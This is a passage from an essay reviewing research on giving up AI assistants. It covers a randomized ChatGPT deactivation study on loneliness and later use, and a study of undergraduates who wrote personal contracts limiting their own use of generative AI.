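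In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. About 84 percent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so the study was mainly about an everyday tool rather than companion chatbots.

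People who stayed away from AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Staying away had no significant effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working. The comparison is less reliable because 26 percent of the control group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the group that stayed away.

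The results also bear on why heavy users fared worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial. If every additional minute with a chatbot made people lonelier, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most from giving it up. In this study, the benefit was unrelated to how much time people said they spent on AI each day, though it was larger for people who had had their accounts for longer. But these participants mostly wanted help with tasks, and heavy use may affect people who want company differently.

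Two weeks after the break ended, people who had stayed away from AI reported spending less time on it than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. This suggests habit formation, but the ChatGPT logs don't clearly support it. Among participants who shared their logs, those who had taken the long break used ChatGPT for an average of 68 minutes less over two weeks than before the study, or about 5 minutes less a day. The difference from the control group could easily have been due to chance.

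The 2018 Facebook study had a similar discrepancy between what people reported and what their phones recorded. Participants may exaggerate a change they think is good for them. In the ChatGPT study, however, only 326 people shared their records, so the logs don't rule out a real reduction. People may also have cut down on other AI assistants, which the ChatGPT records wouldn't show.

As with the Facebook break, learning or a weaker habit could explain the lower use even if people had never overused ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues don't report asking participants how much they wanted to use AI or what they would pay for a limit.

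The payments are also weak evidence of ChatGPT's value. Every participant had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, but the study didn't measure the smallest sum each would accept, and some might have accepted $5. People who turned down $40 weren't in the study, and they may include both those who get the most out of AI and those who find it hardest to stop.

### Rules that students wrote for themselves

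*Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to studying self-set limits. Students in an undergraduate programming course wrote guidelines for their own use of AI in the second week and revisited them after each of two midterm exams. Of 185 students, 23 said they forgot about their guidelines in between, and 21 said they abandoned them under pressure.

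Those 21 students come close to meeting the definition of a self-control problem, because they chose a rule in advance and then broke it. One described turning to AI after starting an assignment "way too last minute". Yet using ChatGPT at that point may have been a sensible way to meet the deadline. If so, the student's self-control had failed days earlier, when they put off the assignment.

The contracts were also much weaker than the limits in the 2020 experiment. Students wrote them as part of the course, so writing one doesn't show that a student wanted to restrict themselves. Nothing stopped students from breaking their contracts, and they had to report their own lapses, which some may have preferred not to do. One in nine is therefore a poor estimate of the share of students who use AI against their better judgment. It also covers help with programming, where AI appeals to students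 because it lets them finish sooner rather than because it makes them want to keep using it.
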